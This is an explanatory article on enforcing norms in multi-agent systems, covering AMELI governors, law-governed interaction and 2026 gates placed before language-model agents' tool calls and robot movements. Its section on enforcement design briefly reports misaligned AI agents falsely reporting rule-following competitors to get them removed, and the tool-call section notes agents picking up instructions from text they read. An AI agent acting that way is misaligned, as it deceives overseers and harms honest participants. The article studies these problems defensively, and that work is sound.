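# Governor, defender and controller agents for enforcing norms in multi-agent systems

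## What does it take to enforce a norm among autonomous agents?

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that choose their own actions and affect one another in a shared environment. Enforcing a norm means either blocking violations or detecting and responding to them. Some designers leave this work to the platform the agents run on. Others add enforcing agents to block, detect, judge or punish violations. A governor filters the messages of one participant, a defender agent watches others and sanctions them, and a controller agent acts on a violator's reputation.

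The word "agent" has had a fairly exact meaning in this field since the 1990s. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) follows Wooldridge and Jennings in defining an agent as autonomous (it acts without step-by-step direction), reactive (it responds to changes around it), proactive (it pursues goals) and socially able (it deals with other agents). Most agents also have a principal, the person or firm they act for.

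A system is open when outsiders may add agents whose code and aims the designer does not know. Garcia-Camino, Noriega and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2005), in *Implementing Norms in Electronic Institutions*, expect such agents to differ in developer, programming language and preferences, and some of them to cheat. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, add that agents may come and go at will, and that some will break rules out of incompetence rather than malice. A member agent is one that takes part for its own ends, subject to the system's norms.

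*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of multi-agent system. In the first, one organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules. In the second, which is federated, several organisations sign up to a common framework. The third is an open environment with no central authority, where the only rules common to everyone are those that the public infrastructure enforces. Agents built on language models now work in shared, open environments. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, give the examples of marketing agents that compete for attention on social media and personal agents that users send to MoltBook, a platform where agents interact with one another.

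### What a norm contains

*A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) uses a deliberately simple definition of a norm as an obligation, permission or prohibition concerning an action or goal, with a condition under which it is active and a deadline for fulfilling it. Norms bind roles rather than named agents. For example, any agent that takes the role of "student" in the group "laboratory" must write a thesis, regardless of who built it. A normative organisation consists of roles, groups and shared goals, together with the norms attached to those roles. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) records a broader definition, agreed by participants at a 2007 workshop, under which a normative multi-agent system also needs mechanisms for making norms known, changing them, reasoning about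 them and detecting when an agent has kept or broken one.

A small market will serve as the example throughout. Buyer agents bid for units of some good, seller agents accept or decline, and the market has two norms:

(a) No buyer may bid for zero units.

(b) A buyer whose offer a seller accepts must pay by a deadline.

In a notation adapted from Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, they look like this:

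```
(a) FORBIDDEN( buyer DO bid(good, units)  IF units = 0 )
(b) OBLIGED( buyer DO pay(seller, price) BEFORE deadline
             IF accepted(offer) )
```

Norm (a) has a condition but no deadline, and it holds for as long as the market is open. Norm (b) takes effect when a seller accepts an offer, and the buyer's obligation ends when it pays. Garcia-Camino and colleagues wrote a very similar rule for an electronic auction, in which the winning bidder has to pay before the agent collecting the money closes the payment session. The same auction gives buyers a time-limited permission to bid, which starts when the auctioneer has offered the item and ends when the auctioneer declares it sold.

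### Why designers do not simply code the norms into the agents

The market would need no enforcement if buyers' programs were incapable of bidding for zero units or withholding payment. Three obstacles stand in the way, and the plainest is that outsiders write the programs. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues treat external agents as black boxes. The market can neither inspect nor change their internals, so it cannot remove a forbidden action from an agent's plans or insert an obligatory one. A designer could require control of every agent's internals as a condition of entry. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this approach with intercepting agents' messages. Interception reduces the agents' autonomy, while control of their internals sacrifices their diversity and, with it,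 the openness of an open market. Electronic institutions, systems in which agents interact only through structured conversations whose rules are run by software, therefore keep the rules of interaction separate from the agents' internals, as *Institutional AI* (2026) points out.

Norms also change. The market may shorten its payment deadline or decide that bids for fewer than five units are a nuisance too. The rule's owner only has to edit it once if it is kept in one place outside the agents. If it is instead written into several hundred programs, each belonging to a different principal, every principal has to make the edit, and some won't want to.

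The remaining obstacle is that a well-behaved agent may have a good reason to break a norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that refuses a command to cross at a green light because it detects a car running the red. Almost anyone would want both agents to break these rules, but a taxi with the speed limit built in could not. Boella and colleagues conclude that, because norms are general directives written ahead of time, agents in charge of enforcement should leave members room to deviate when circumstances differ from those the norm was made for.

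### Blocking a violation or responding to it

Enforcement from outside the agents takes two forms. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by stopping the forbidden action before it takes effect. Enforcement after the fact lets the violation happen, then detects it, judges it and applies a sanction. Noriega and colleagues credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot and call the second form "regulation", while Boissier and Hübner call it just "enforcement".

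Norm (a) suits regimentation very well because every bid passes through the market's software before it reaches the sellers. The software discards any bid for zero units, whether the buyer was malicious, badly programmed or unaware of the rule.

A filter cannot enforce norm (b), because an agent breaks it by not sending a message. The filter can block messages, but it cannot make an agent send one. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) makes the general point that a system can prevent the breach of an obligation only if it can force the agent to act, and an autonomous agent by definition decides for itself. The remaining option is to attach consequences to a breach. The seller can keep the goods until the money arrives, or refuse to deal with that buyer again, but the buyer may still decide that not paying is worth it.

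The market could guarantee payment by holding every buyer's money in advance and transferring the price itself as soon as a seller accepts. Payment would then be an operation of the platform rather than an obligation on the buyer, and buyers would have to lock up funds and trust the market with them. This approach also works only for what the market's own records cover. Noriega and colleagues make the same distinction using a bank, which can ensure that no account is ever overdrawn because the account exists inside its system, but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

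The same limit applies to prohibitions. A ban on zero-unit bids is easy to regiment because bids pass through the market, but a ban on secret price agreements between buyers is not easy to regiment if the buyers can talk elsewhere. The rule of thumb that designers can regiment prohibitions but not obligations is therefore roughly right, provided the forbidden act has to pass through something the system controls. Even then, regimentation may not make violations impossible. The standard illustration is a station gate that opens only for a valid ticket, and Andrighetto and colleagues remark that a determined passenger could still break the gate.

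Slavkovik and colleagues warn against regimenting every possible norm in systems that people share with software. Designers may be tempted to do so because blocking an action is much easier in a digital environment than in a physical one. But if nobody can break a rule, there is no way around it in an emergency, and its designers can't learn from violations that the rule is bad. Neither concern matters much for a ban on bids of zero units, and it is hard to think of an emergency that would require such a bid.

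### From a missed deadline to a sanction

Suppose the deadline under norm (b) passes and the seller has no money. Boissier and Hübner break the response into detecting that the norm is unfulfilled, evaluating whether this counts as a violation, judging whether the violation deserves a sanction, and carrying out the sanction. They think detection can be automatic, but evaluation and judgement need deliberation.

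Detection here is nearly mechanical. The seller's acceptance activates the obligation, and the market notes the time. When the time is up, the software checks for a payment. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend a shared clock in the platform that signals each expired deadline, because an enforcer that checked a large number of deadlines every second would use a lot of computation. They also insist that the violation occurs only once the allowed time has run out. In the logical theories they were trying to put into practice, by contrast, an agent has to fulfil an obligation the instant it arises, which no real program can do.

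Before a fact counts as a violation, someone or something has to evaluate whether it fits the norm's condition and whether another rule takes precedence. If the market's record contains no payment, the buyer may still have paid by bank transfer, which the market can't observe, or the seller may have cancelled the sale before the deadline, ending the obligation.

Once a violation is established, an enforcer has to judge how to respond, and two reasonable enforcers can judge differently. Nardin and colleagues describe three neighbours who pool the output of their solar panels because a broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour for at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and only $0.02 below that. Mary neglects the recommended servicing, her panel fails, and the group misses the threshold. John and Joseph agree about what happened and that it broke the agreement. John has had good experiences with Mary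 and lets it go, while Joseph has had none and tells others that she is unreliable.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the institution sort intentional violations by the agents' reasons. It would punish a plain violation and waive the penalty for a justified exception. It would still penalize an agent that openly breaks a norm to protest it, but would log the case as a sign that the norm may need reform. It would also penalize a troll, which breaks norms to be seen breaking them, and give it no influence on reform. This sorting depends on agents giving reasons for what they did. Slavkovik and colleagues argue from examples and did not build a system, so it is unclear how well an institution could tell a genuine reason from an invented one.

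The last step is the sanction, which Nardin and colleagues define as a reaction to a violation or to compliance that is meant to promote compliance, so a reward is also a sanction. A fine or suspension affects its target directly, while a bad report works through other agents, who may later refuse to trade with the target. Once someone has chosen the sanction, the market can again carry it out automatically, at least where it controls what the sanction takes away. The sanction's effect is less certain. Ghoroghi observes that sanctions of this type work only if the agent values what the institution controls, and a buyer that plans to make one purchase and disappear does not value its standing.

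Designers can also automate the whole sequence. Garcia-Camino and colleagues include a rule that takes ten units off an agent's credit if it has not reported a delivery by a set date. The missed date triggers the deduction, and nobody judges the case. For a norm as clear as "pay by Friday", this is workable, fast and predictable. But a buyer with a good excuse is still penalised, because the rule has no step for hearing excuses. How much deliberation enforcement needs therefore depends on how many of the awkward cases the norm's designer foresaw.

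### What to ask of an enforcement design

An enforcer can act before or after a norm is broken, and each option has a drawback. A filter that blocks a message before it arrives prevents the harm, but it has to decide immediately with whatever information it has. An enforcer that acts afterwards has time to collect evidence, but the injured party, for example a seller who hasn't been paid, has to wait.

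An enforcer is limited by what it can observe. Even one that reads every message in the market cannot see a bank transfer or a private conversation. *Institutional AI* describes detecting violations under limited observability as a persistent bottleneck in open systems.

Boella and colleagues point out that every norm takes resources to process, communicate, maintain and enforce. They therefore conclude that when violations of a norm increase, the usual remedy should be to change or drop the norm rather than police it harder.

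Any design also depends on someone being honest. Members may have to trust the operator of a filter with all their messages, or the enforcer may have to trust members who report one another. Ye and Steinhardt tested a simple mechanism that removed any agent that another agent reported, and misaligned agents used it to falsely report competitors that had followed the rules.

Finally, someone has to be accountable for errors. Noriega and colleagues hold that the people or firms behind member agents bear the consequences of what those agents do. Ghoroghi leaves open who audits the enforcer itself, and what recourse exists when it wrongly blocks an action or wrongly lets one through. A buyer whose valid bid was discarded by the market, or who paid a fine for a debt already settled, needs a person or office with the power to correct the error.

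## How does a governor stop a forbidden message?

In an electronic institution, a governor can stop a member's message because the member can reach others only through that governor, which belongs to the institution. Whether the governor passes a message on depends on which conversation the member is in and what stage that conversation has reached.

### Roles, scenes and transitions

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) illustrates electronic institutions with a double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices. Every agent in the auction plays a role, such as trader or trade manager.

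A scene is a group meeting with a fixed protocol. In the market's meeting room scene, traders send a trade manager their requests to buy or sell. When enough traders want the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room, where the auction takes place. The market has one meeting room, but many trade rooms can run at once. It also has an entry scene and an exit scene.

The protocol of a scene is a graph whose nodes are the possible states of the conversation. Each arc between states carries either a message pattern or a timeout. The pattern specifies which role may send what to which other role, with blanks for details such as quantity and price. A message that fits the pattern moves the conversation along the arc, and a timeout does the same if nobody sends a valid message in time. The scene records the values that agents fill in, and designers can use this record in constraints on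 an arc. For example, a constraint can limit buyers to accepting the lowest offer after a round of bids and offers. The protocol also sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role, and the states in which agents in each role may enter or leave.

Transitions connect the scenes. An agent going from the meeting room to a trade room passes through a transition and changes its role from trader to buyer or seller. Some transitions let an agent choose among several scenes, while others make agents wait for one another before moving on.

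Designers draw all this in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, which saves the specification as a file. AMELI, a layer of software (middleware) between the agents and the network, loads the file and runs the institution. It can run any institution drawn in ISLANDER, so an owner can change the market's rules by loading a new file, without reprogramming anything.

### The four kinds of agent inside AMELI

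AMELI is itself a multi-agent system, with four kinds of agent. They cooperate because the same developers built them all. Members can communicate with only one kind, the governors, which form AMELI's public layer.

| Agent | What it does | How many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institution manager | Starts the institution, admits agents, creates new scenes | One |
| Transition manager | Controls movement through a transition | One per transition |
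| Scene manager | Runs the protocol of a scene | One per running scene |
| Governor | Passes messages between a member and the institution, tracks the member's obligations | One per member |

An institution with *n* participants, *s* running scenes and *t* transitions needs 1 + *n* + *s* + *t* additional agents. A market with 100 participants, 13 running scenes and 3 transitions would need 117 additional agents. Scene managers disappear when their scenes finish, but each participant always has its own governor, including the market's staff, such as the trade manager.

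To take part, a member only needs to be able to open a communication channel to its governor and use a small set of standard requests. Its programming language and internal design don't matter.

### The path of one message

Suppose a buyer in a trade room wants to submit a demand, as the double auction calls a buyer's bid.

1. The buyer sends its governor a request that identifies the conversation, the action (saying something in a scene) and the content.
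2. The governor replies that it agrees to process the request, refuses it as incorrect, or does not understand it.
3. If it agrees, the governor forwards the message to the scene manager of that trade room.
4. The scene manager looks at the arcs leading out of the conversation's current state. The message has to match the pattern on one of them and satisfy the constraints attached to that arc.
5. If the message is valid, the scene manager moves the conversation to its next state, records the new values and sends the message to the governors of the addressees, which deliver it to their members. The buyer's governor reports success.
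6. If the message is invalid, the scene manager does not pass it on and the conversation stays where it was. The buyer's governor reports a failure and gives the reason.

Esteva and colleagues show a monitoring screen from a run of the market with a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers in one trade room. A buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 EUR. This violated a constraint in the specification that implements norm (a) of the small market, the ban on bids for zero units. The scene manager therefore rejected the message, and BIGWire's governor reported the failed action.

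The screen lists the attempt among the scene's events, but Esteva and colleagues describe no penalty for it. A penalty isn't obviously needed, since the sellers never received the demand and BIGWire could still submit a better one.

Governors need scene managers mainly because a message's validity can depend on when it is sent. For example, a demand for ten units fits the protocol while the scene is collecting demands, but not after the round has closed. A filter that checked only the message's text could not tell these cases apart.

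*Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, 2010) describes a later version in which the governors do more of the checking. Each governor keeps a copy of the institution's changing state, tests its member's messages against that copy, and forwards only those that comply. This stops a forbidden message one step earlier and leaves scene managers with less to do, but all the copies have to stay up to date.

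### Whether the design scales

Esteva and colleagues list scalability among the requirements for such middleware, because an open institution may attract large and changing populations of agents. They argue briefly that AMELI meets this requirement because it can use JADE, a platform for running agents, to carry its messages, and JADE makes it easy to spread AMELI's agents over several machines. They report no measurements of delay, throughput or the largest population they tried, so the 2004 paper leaves AMELI's scalability untested.

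The argument is plausible up to a point, because most of the work takes place inside scenes, and a market can open a second trade room with its own manager on another machine. But a crowded scene still has only one manager. Messages also take more steps than they would with direct contact. Not counting replies to the sender, a message from one member to another takes four steps (member, governor, scene manager, governor, member) instead of one, and a message to ten recipients takes 22 instead of ten.

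Later work reduced the dependence on central managers. *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*, a survey by de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, covers a version of AMELI converted to run over a peer-to-peer network. Law-governed interaction, a separate line of work, gives each member a law controller and needs no shared manager.

### Two rules for every obligation

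A governor can enforce prohibitions just by checking each message as it arrives. To enforce obligations, it also has to keep track of what its member is obliged to do. It does this with a rule engine, a program that stores facts and carries out an instruction whenever they match a rule's conditions. The facts are the messages the member has sent and received.

AMELI splits every norm into a rule that activates the obligation and a rule that retires it. Take norm (b) of the small market, under which a buyer must pay once a seller has accepted its offer. If the price is 180 EUR, the two rules look like this in simplified form:

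```
Rule 1 (activation)
IF    seller has said accept(offer, price) in the trade room
THEN  add the obligation: buyer must say pay(seller, price)
                          in the payment scene
      add Rule 2, with this seller and this price filled in

Rule 2 (fulfilment)
IF    buyer has said pay(seller, 180 EUR) in the payment scene
THEN  remove the obligation
      remove Rule 2
```

At the start, the governor holds only Rule 1. Each acceptance creates a copy of Rule 2 with its own seller and price. A buyer that owes 180 EUR to one seller and 40 EUR to another therefore has two obligations, and paying one does not cancel the other. The governor notifies its member when an obligation arises or ends, and the member can ask for a list of what it still owes.

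If the buyer never pays, Rule 2 never fires and the obligation stays on the list. The governor can record the debt, but it cannot make the buyer send the payment message. The 2004 form of a norm cannot include a deadline or a sanction, so a designer would have to add a rule like the one from Garcia-Camino and colleagues, which takes credit from an agent that misses a deadline.

Ceballos and colleagues confirm that this was a general limit of the platform, which could not force an agent to act, move it from one scene to another, or terminate it. They focus on a different consequence, deadlock. If a conversation can continue only when a certain agent speaks, and that agent is busy elsewhere or has stalled, every other agent in the scene has to wait. In their example, a university audits its academics' files, and an internal agent must take each file through several steps. They propose a "dispatcher"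 agent that invites suitable agents into the stalled scene and creates new ones if none are available. This helps when the missing agent is one of the institution's own and a substitute will do, but not when a buyer refuses to pay, because no other agent can pay on its behalf.

Designers can still make non-payment inconvenient. Noriega and colleagues suggest that a system may check for pending obligations before it lets an agent leave. But a buyer with nothing left to do in the market would not mind being stuck there, so stronger remedies rely on something the buyer handed over beforehand.

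Noriega, in *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006), describes such a remedy in MASFIT, a system that lets software agents bid at several Spanish fish auctions at the same time. The auction house must pay the seller for every item sold, whether or not the buyer pays, so it requires buyers to set up a credit line or an escrow arrangement when they sign their contract. The governor ensures that any bid that counts as a commitment is recorded, and the contract lets the auction house collect payment for it.

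### Objections to strict governors

The most common complaint about governors is that they are rigid. In MASFIT, as Noriega puts it, "infractions are impossible". A buyer's agent can send only the messages that the protocol allows, when it allows them, and is free only to choose the values to fill in. It could not propose paying in two instalments, for example, unless the designer had drawn an arc for that proposal.

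Noriega acknowledges this and considers it a reasonable trade-off. Strict enforcement gives clients reliability, fairness and accountability, and the freedom to choose one's bids is enough for an auction. He contrasts MASFIT with Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system, which leaves participants considerable leeway. Compranet enforces basic steps and deadlines, but a procurement takes one to three months and involves documents that people have to interpret. For the rest it relies on publicity, the opposed interests of buyers and suppliers, heavy penalties, and a central office that makes the final decision. This defence of governors is therefore limited to activities whose rules someone can write out completely in advance. Other researchers object on the question of who should judge rather than how strict the rules are, because middleware of this kind takes decisions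 away from the agents.

Because members cannot work around a badly designed rule, a formal specification of a well-designed institution is useful. *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, provides one in Z, a mathematical language for describing software. It defines the data an institution must keep and 15 operations that change that data. Agents trigger six of these operations, such as speaking or asking to join, and the infrastructure triggers the other nine.

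The specification requires every institution to meet several conditions, one of which is that a role that can enter a scene must be able to reach a later state where it can leave. d'Inverno and colleagues check this by hand for a fish auction. In the correct design, both the auctioneer and the buyers can leave from the final state. In a faulty version, the designer has listed an exit for the buyers but not for the auctioneer, who would be trapped in the scene. Checking the condition reveals the mistake before any agent joins.

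The framework's developers acknowledge that ISLANDER checks only some of the properties in the specification, and that no automatic method exists for proving that an institution built with the tools satisfies the whole model. The framework also has no operations for changing a protocol or adding scenes while the institution is running. The owner can load a new file, but members can't revise the rules during a run.

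Another objection is that agents sometimes ought to break a rule, like the driverless taxi in a medical emergency. A governor cannot take such a reason into account, because it only checks whether a message fits the protocol and blocks any message that does not. d'Inverno and colleagues report this argument and a second one, that legal systems also rely on norms people can break. They reply that the model does not require or rule out any particular form of enforcement. A designer can allow an action that breaks a norm and add agents with policing roles to deal with the consequences.

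This reply is correct, but it depends on the designer foreseeing the violation and drawing a path for it. An emergency that nobody foresaw remains blocked. Noriega later moved further in this direction. In his own contribution to a 2013 chapter written with colleagues, under the heading "Designing for Noncompliance", he holds that strict blocking is unavoidable for the basics, such as the shared vocabulary and the form of messages, but that most systems also need norms that agents can break. In some cases, he suggests, the system could let offenders argue their case, which might also help to improve the rules.

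Governors control only messages, but many norms concern what happens outside the system. d'Inverno and colleagues answer that an institution can represent physical acts as messages. In correspondence chess, a player makes a move by communicating it, whether by post or email. When an auctioneer declares a box of fish sold, the declaration can trigger a payment from the buyer's bank account to the auction house.

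The chess example works because a chess move is only a change in the state of the game, which the players can track by letter. With a box of fish, the message "delivered" can be false. Noriega's answer is that contracts and laws must tie the institution's messages to the world, as the MASFIT contracts do by making both sides liable. An injured party can then hold someone responsible, but false messages are still possible, and secret price agreements between buyers still bypass the institution. d'Inverno and colleagues accept a similar limit, saying that their model does not apply to systems whose members are unable or unwilling to comply with any governance.

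### Gates before tool calls

Agents built on language models act mostly through tool calls, structured requests that other software carries out, such as "cancel this booking" or "send this email". Several systems from 2026 put a gate between the agent and its tools, as a governor sits between a member and the institution. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) places its middleware for language-model agents in the tradition of AMELI, a connection found in a later literature review. Most of these gates supervise one agent working for one owner, so they guard a database or an email account rather than a conversation among strangers.

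*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states most clearly what such a gate can guarantee. The model may only propose actions from a finite list, an ordinary program with no language model in it decides whether to authorise each one, and a separate component carries out the authorised ones. If the program is correct and every action has to pass through it, no output of the model can cause an action that is off the list or that the program denies. The guarantee covers only authorisation, so an agent can still do something foolish with the actions it is allowed to take, just as a buyer in the double auction can make a ruinous but valid bid. Whether such guarantees hold for every agent in practice has to be tested by experiment.

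Newer gates have more possible responses than AMELI's success or failure. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the gate can allow a call, deny it or escalate it. If the agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable, the gate always denies the call. Every decision is recorded in a signed log entry. *Agentao* (2026) has an option similar to escalation, which prompts for confirmation before the call goes ahead. It also arranges its rules in layers so that a general permission cannot override a restriction made for one task. Escalation takes up a person's time, but that person can consider circumstances the rules left out, which partly answers the objection about justified violations.

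Some gates check facts that a governor never considered. *ActGov* (2026) checks where the values in a tool call came from. A bank account number may be harmless if the user typed it but dangerous if the agent copied it from a stranger's email, even though the call looks the same. A language model labels the origin of each value, and fixed rules then determine whether to allow the call. AMELI did not need these labels because it treated every message as the member's own and held the member to it. An agent built on a language model can pick up instructions from the text it reads, so a message it sends may express someone else's wishes.

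*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that read the current database before the agent changes it. For example, a gate checks whether an airline reservation is eligible for cancellation and, if it isn't, rejects the call with a structured reason. On the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, these gates prevented a meaningful share of the cases in which an agent left the data in a wrong state without any visible error. The gain was repeated on a separate set of tasks. The gates applied simple rules without a language model, so the experiment is good evidence that plain checks like AMELI's still catch errors that capable agents make.

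A gate can also steer the agent towards an allowed action. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks a tool that changes data until the policy's prerequisites are met, including the user's consent where the policy requires it. Meanwhile, the agent receives guidance on what to do next. This resembles a scene protocol, in which a payment message becomes valid only after an acceptance, except that nobody has to draw the protocol's graph beforehand. However, a language model decides whether the written prerequisites have been met, and it can misread them.

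*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two methods. Code first checks for violations that the records establish, and a model then answers questions about the policy and the conversation. When the gate flags a call, the agent receives the reasons and can correct the call, ask the user for missing information, or resubmit the same call if it judges the call correct. After a second flag, the feedback directs the agent to respond to the user instead. BIGWire's governor also gave a reason for the failure. Resubmitting the same message makes sense only when the first judgment may have been wrong, so resubmitting a demand for 0 units to BIGWire's governor would have been pointless because the constraint was exact.

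### Gates before a robot's movements

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that controls a robot's physical acts by sitting between its planning software and its motors. The paper cites electronic institutions as an early form of this layer. When the planner requests a capability, such as grasping an object, the layer checks whether the robot has permission to use it in its current surroundings. The layer can allow the request, deny it, refer it to a person, or modify it to comply with the policy. In AMELI, the scene manager cannot modify a message and can only accept or reject it.

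Qin and colleagues tested the layer in simulation, on a robot arm with a mobile base. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, the same share as two simpler filters modelled on earlier robot-safety systems. In one tally of 1,000 trials, it blocked 490 unauthorised actions, let 17 through and rejected no legitimate ones. The logs show that no request bypassed the checks, so the 17 got through because the rules did not recognise them as violations. The mathematical guarantee covers only whether every action is checked, not whether the rules are right. Qin and colleagues also warn that the absence of false rejections reflects the simulation's clear line between permitted and forbidden actions, which real deployments are unlikely to have.

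The layer's main addition is that it supervises a movement after allowing it to start. A message in an electronic institution takes effect at once, but a robot's movement takes time, and a person may walk into its path partway through. The layer therefore monitors the movement and can pause it, stop it, reverse it or hand control to a person. In the simulation, this supervision cut the share of violations after which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. The layer detected 61.3% of violations that arose during a movement, while the two filters, which had no monitoring, detected none.

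The 61.3% figure is weak evidence about real robots, because the experimenters set the probability of detection for each type of environment, and those probabilities averaged about 60%. The system did worst at detecting people coming too close, which it caught only 24.8% of the time. It checked for people only when it was in the mode for spaces shared with humans.

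## Can messages be filtered without a shared manager?

Law-governed interaction filters messages without a shared manager, whereas a governor in AMELI depends on a scene manager to keep the shared record of how far a conversation has got. Every member has its own message filter. All the filters apply the same written law, and each decides from what it has recorded about its own member. Minsky and Ungureanu describe this design and a working version called Moses in *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000). They call the filters "controllers"; the name "law controllers" distinguishes them from controllers that act on a member's reputation.

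Minsky and Ungureanu wanted to avoid a central coordinator that intercepts every message, because it becomes a bottleneck as the group grows and stops everything if it fails. They also thought many rules could be enforced without one. In their main example, many clients share a database, and each query uses one unit of the client's budget. A regulator hands out the budgets, and a client may give part of its own to another client. Whether a client may send a query depends only on that client's budget.

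### One law, applied locally

A law in this system is a function. Its inputs are an event at one member, such as a message being sent or arriving, and that member's control state, which is a set of recorded facts. Its output, called a ruling, is a list of operations for the controller to carry out. Minsky (2014), in *Dependable Management of Untrusted Distributed Systems*, writes this as

*L* : *E* × *S* → *O*\*

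where *E* is the set of events, *S* the set of possible control states, and *O*\* the set of finite sequences of operations. The operations include changing the control state, forwarding a message and delivering one. If the sequence is empty, nothing happens and the message goes no further.

A ruling can depend only on the event and the control state of the member where the event occurs, and it can order operations only at that member. These operations include forwarding messages, which is the only way members can affect one another's control states. The controller maintains the control state, which the member cannot change directly.

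To join a group, a member obtains a controller and asks the group's secretary for admission. The secretary loads the law and an initial control state into the controller. It keeps the list of members but does not handle the messages they exchange.

### Two rulings for each message

Suppose client X has a budget of 5 and wants to give 2 units to client Y.

1. X sends its controller the message "move 2 units to Y". This is a "sent" event.
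2. The controller applies the law to X's control state. The amount isn't negative and doesn't exceed X's budget, so the ruling is to reduce the budget to 3 and forward a different message, "give 2 units", to Y's controller.
3. The message reaches Y's controller, which is an "arrived" event. The second controller applies the same law to Y's control state. The ruling is to raise Y's budget by 2 and deliver the message to Y.

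Only the regulator may send a "give" message directly. A client's transfer becomes one in step 2, only after the client's controller has deducted the units. Each controller finishes one ruling for a member before starting the next, so X cannot spend the same units twice by sending two messages in quick succession. If a network failure stops the controller from forwarding the message, another rule restores X's 2 units. Transfers between clients therefore never increase the total budget, even though no controller computes that total.

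### The payment norm as a law

The small market's ban on zero-unit bids, norm (a), and its payment deadline, norm (b), fit into one law. In simplified form, with a deadline of 24 hours, the main rules are:

```
R1  WHEN  buyer sends bid(offer, units, price) to seller
    IF    units > 0 and buyer is not suspended
    THEN  record bid(offer, seller, price)
          forward the message

R2  WHEN  accept(offer) arrives at buyer from seller
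    IF    bid(offer, seller, price) is on record
    THEN  replace it with debt(offer, seller, price)
          impose obligation pay(offer), due in 24 hours
          deliver the message

R3  WHEN  buyer sends pay(offer, price) to seller
    IF    debt(offer, seller, price) is on record
    THEN  remove the debt
          repeal obligation pay(offer)
          forward the message

R4  WHEN  obligation pay(offer) comes due
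    THEN  mark buyer as suspended
          send unpaid(offer) to seller
```

All four rules run at the buyer's controller. Further rules, left out here, pass the messages on at the seller's end.

An obligation in this system is a timer that triggers a consequence. Unless the obligation is repealed, the controller carries out R4 when the time is up, whatever the buyer is doing. AMELI's 2004 norms had no equivalent.

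The buyer's controller holds some of the facts it needs and has to receive the rest:

| Fact | Where the buyer's controller gets it |
| --- | --- |
| What the buyer bid, and whether it is suspended | Its own record |
| Whether the deadline has passed | Its own clock |
| That the seller accepted the offer | The seller's message |
| That the seller cancelled the sale | A message from the seller, plus a rule for handling it |
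| That the buyer paid by bank transfer | A receipt from the bank, plus a rule for handling it |
| How many sales other members have made today | Nowhere, unless someone counts them and sends the total |

A suspended buyer could rejoin under another name and receive a clean control state, unless the secretary checks who it is.

R4 could be made stronger because a law controller can send messages that its member did not write. In an amended version of the database law, if a client makes no query for ten seconds, its controller takes its remaining budget and sends it back to the regulator. If buyers deposited their money in advance and their control states held it, as clients' control states hold their budgets, R4 could have the buyer's controller send the price to the seller.

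### How to tell that a controller is genuine

R2 is safe only if the seller's acceptance came through a controller running the same law. Each controller therefore attaches a hash of its law to every message it forwards. A hash is a short string computed from a text so that two different texts are very unlikely to produce the same string. The receiving controller accepts the message only if the hash matches the hash of its own law.

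A matching hash doesn't prove that the sender's controller obeys the law. Someone could write a fake controller that attaches the right hash but sends "give 2 units" without deducting anything. Minsky and Ungureanu are mainly concerned with accidental violations, and they think getting controllers from a reputable server is enough to prevent those, much as people trust a standard email program. To guard against malice, an authority has to certify the controllers and the machines they run on, and controllers have to sign their messages and check one another's signatures.

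Minsky and Ungureanu report that Moses could do this signing. But Minsky wrote in 2014 that the implementation at that time used neither signatures nor encryption, which he called "rather expensive". He also thought the correctness of the controllers was the hardest condition to guarantee. This is a serious gap for a market among strangers.

In *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, Minsky (2014) proposes that a trustworthy company run the controllers as a service. He argues that the controllers deserve more trust than the members' own programs because they are generic, like compilers, and developers can test them thoroughly. He adds that a set of controllers has no single point of attack. This argument is good for attempts to shut the system down but weaker for fraud, because one corrupted controller could create false budget.

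Members can also avoid the controllers by contacting each other directly. Minsky argues that they often have a reason not to. Suppose a company's budget office credits a department for its services only if the department reports its income under the law. The department must then take orders under the law, so its customers must place them that way, and the customers' controllers keep them within their budgets. In the small market, a seller that wants R4's protection likewise has a reason to refuse bids sent outside the system. The argument fails if both sides gain by going outside the system, as buyers do when they secretly agree on prices.

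### What the filtering costs

Minsky and Ungureanu define relative overhead as the additional time a message takes because of the filtering, divided by the time it would take if sent directly. An overhead of 1 means that the message takes twice as long. They calculated the following values from typical figures, assuming 1 millisecond for a ruling, 5 for a message on a local network and 100 for a message over a wide-area network:

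| Arrangement | Wide-area network | Local network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each controller on its member's own machine | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Controllers on remote machines | 2 | not given |
| One central coordinator, not congested | 1 | 1.4 |

The lowest overhead, 0.02, applies when each member hosts its own controller and could tamper with it. Minsky and Ungureanu advise against this arrangement where tampering is a concern. With trusted controllers elsewhere on the internet, a message makes three long trips instead of one, and the overhead is twice that of a central coordinator. If two members share a trusted controller, the overhead can fall to about 1.

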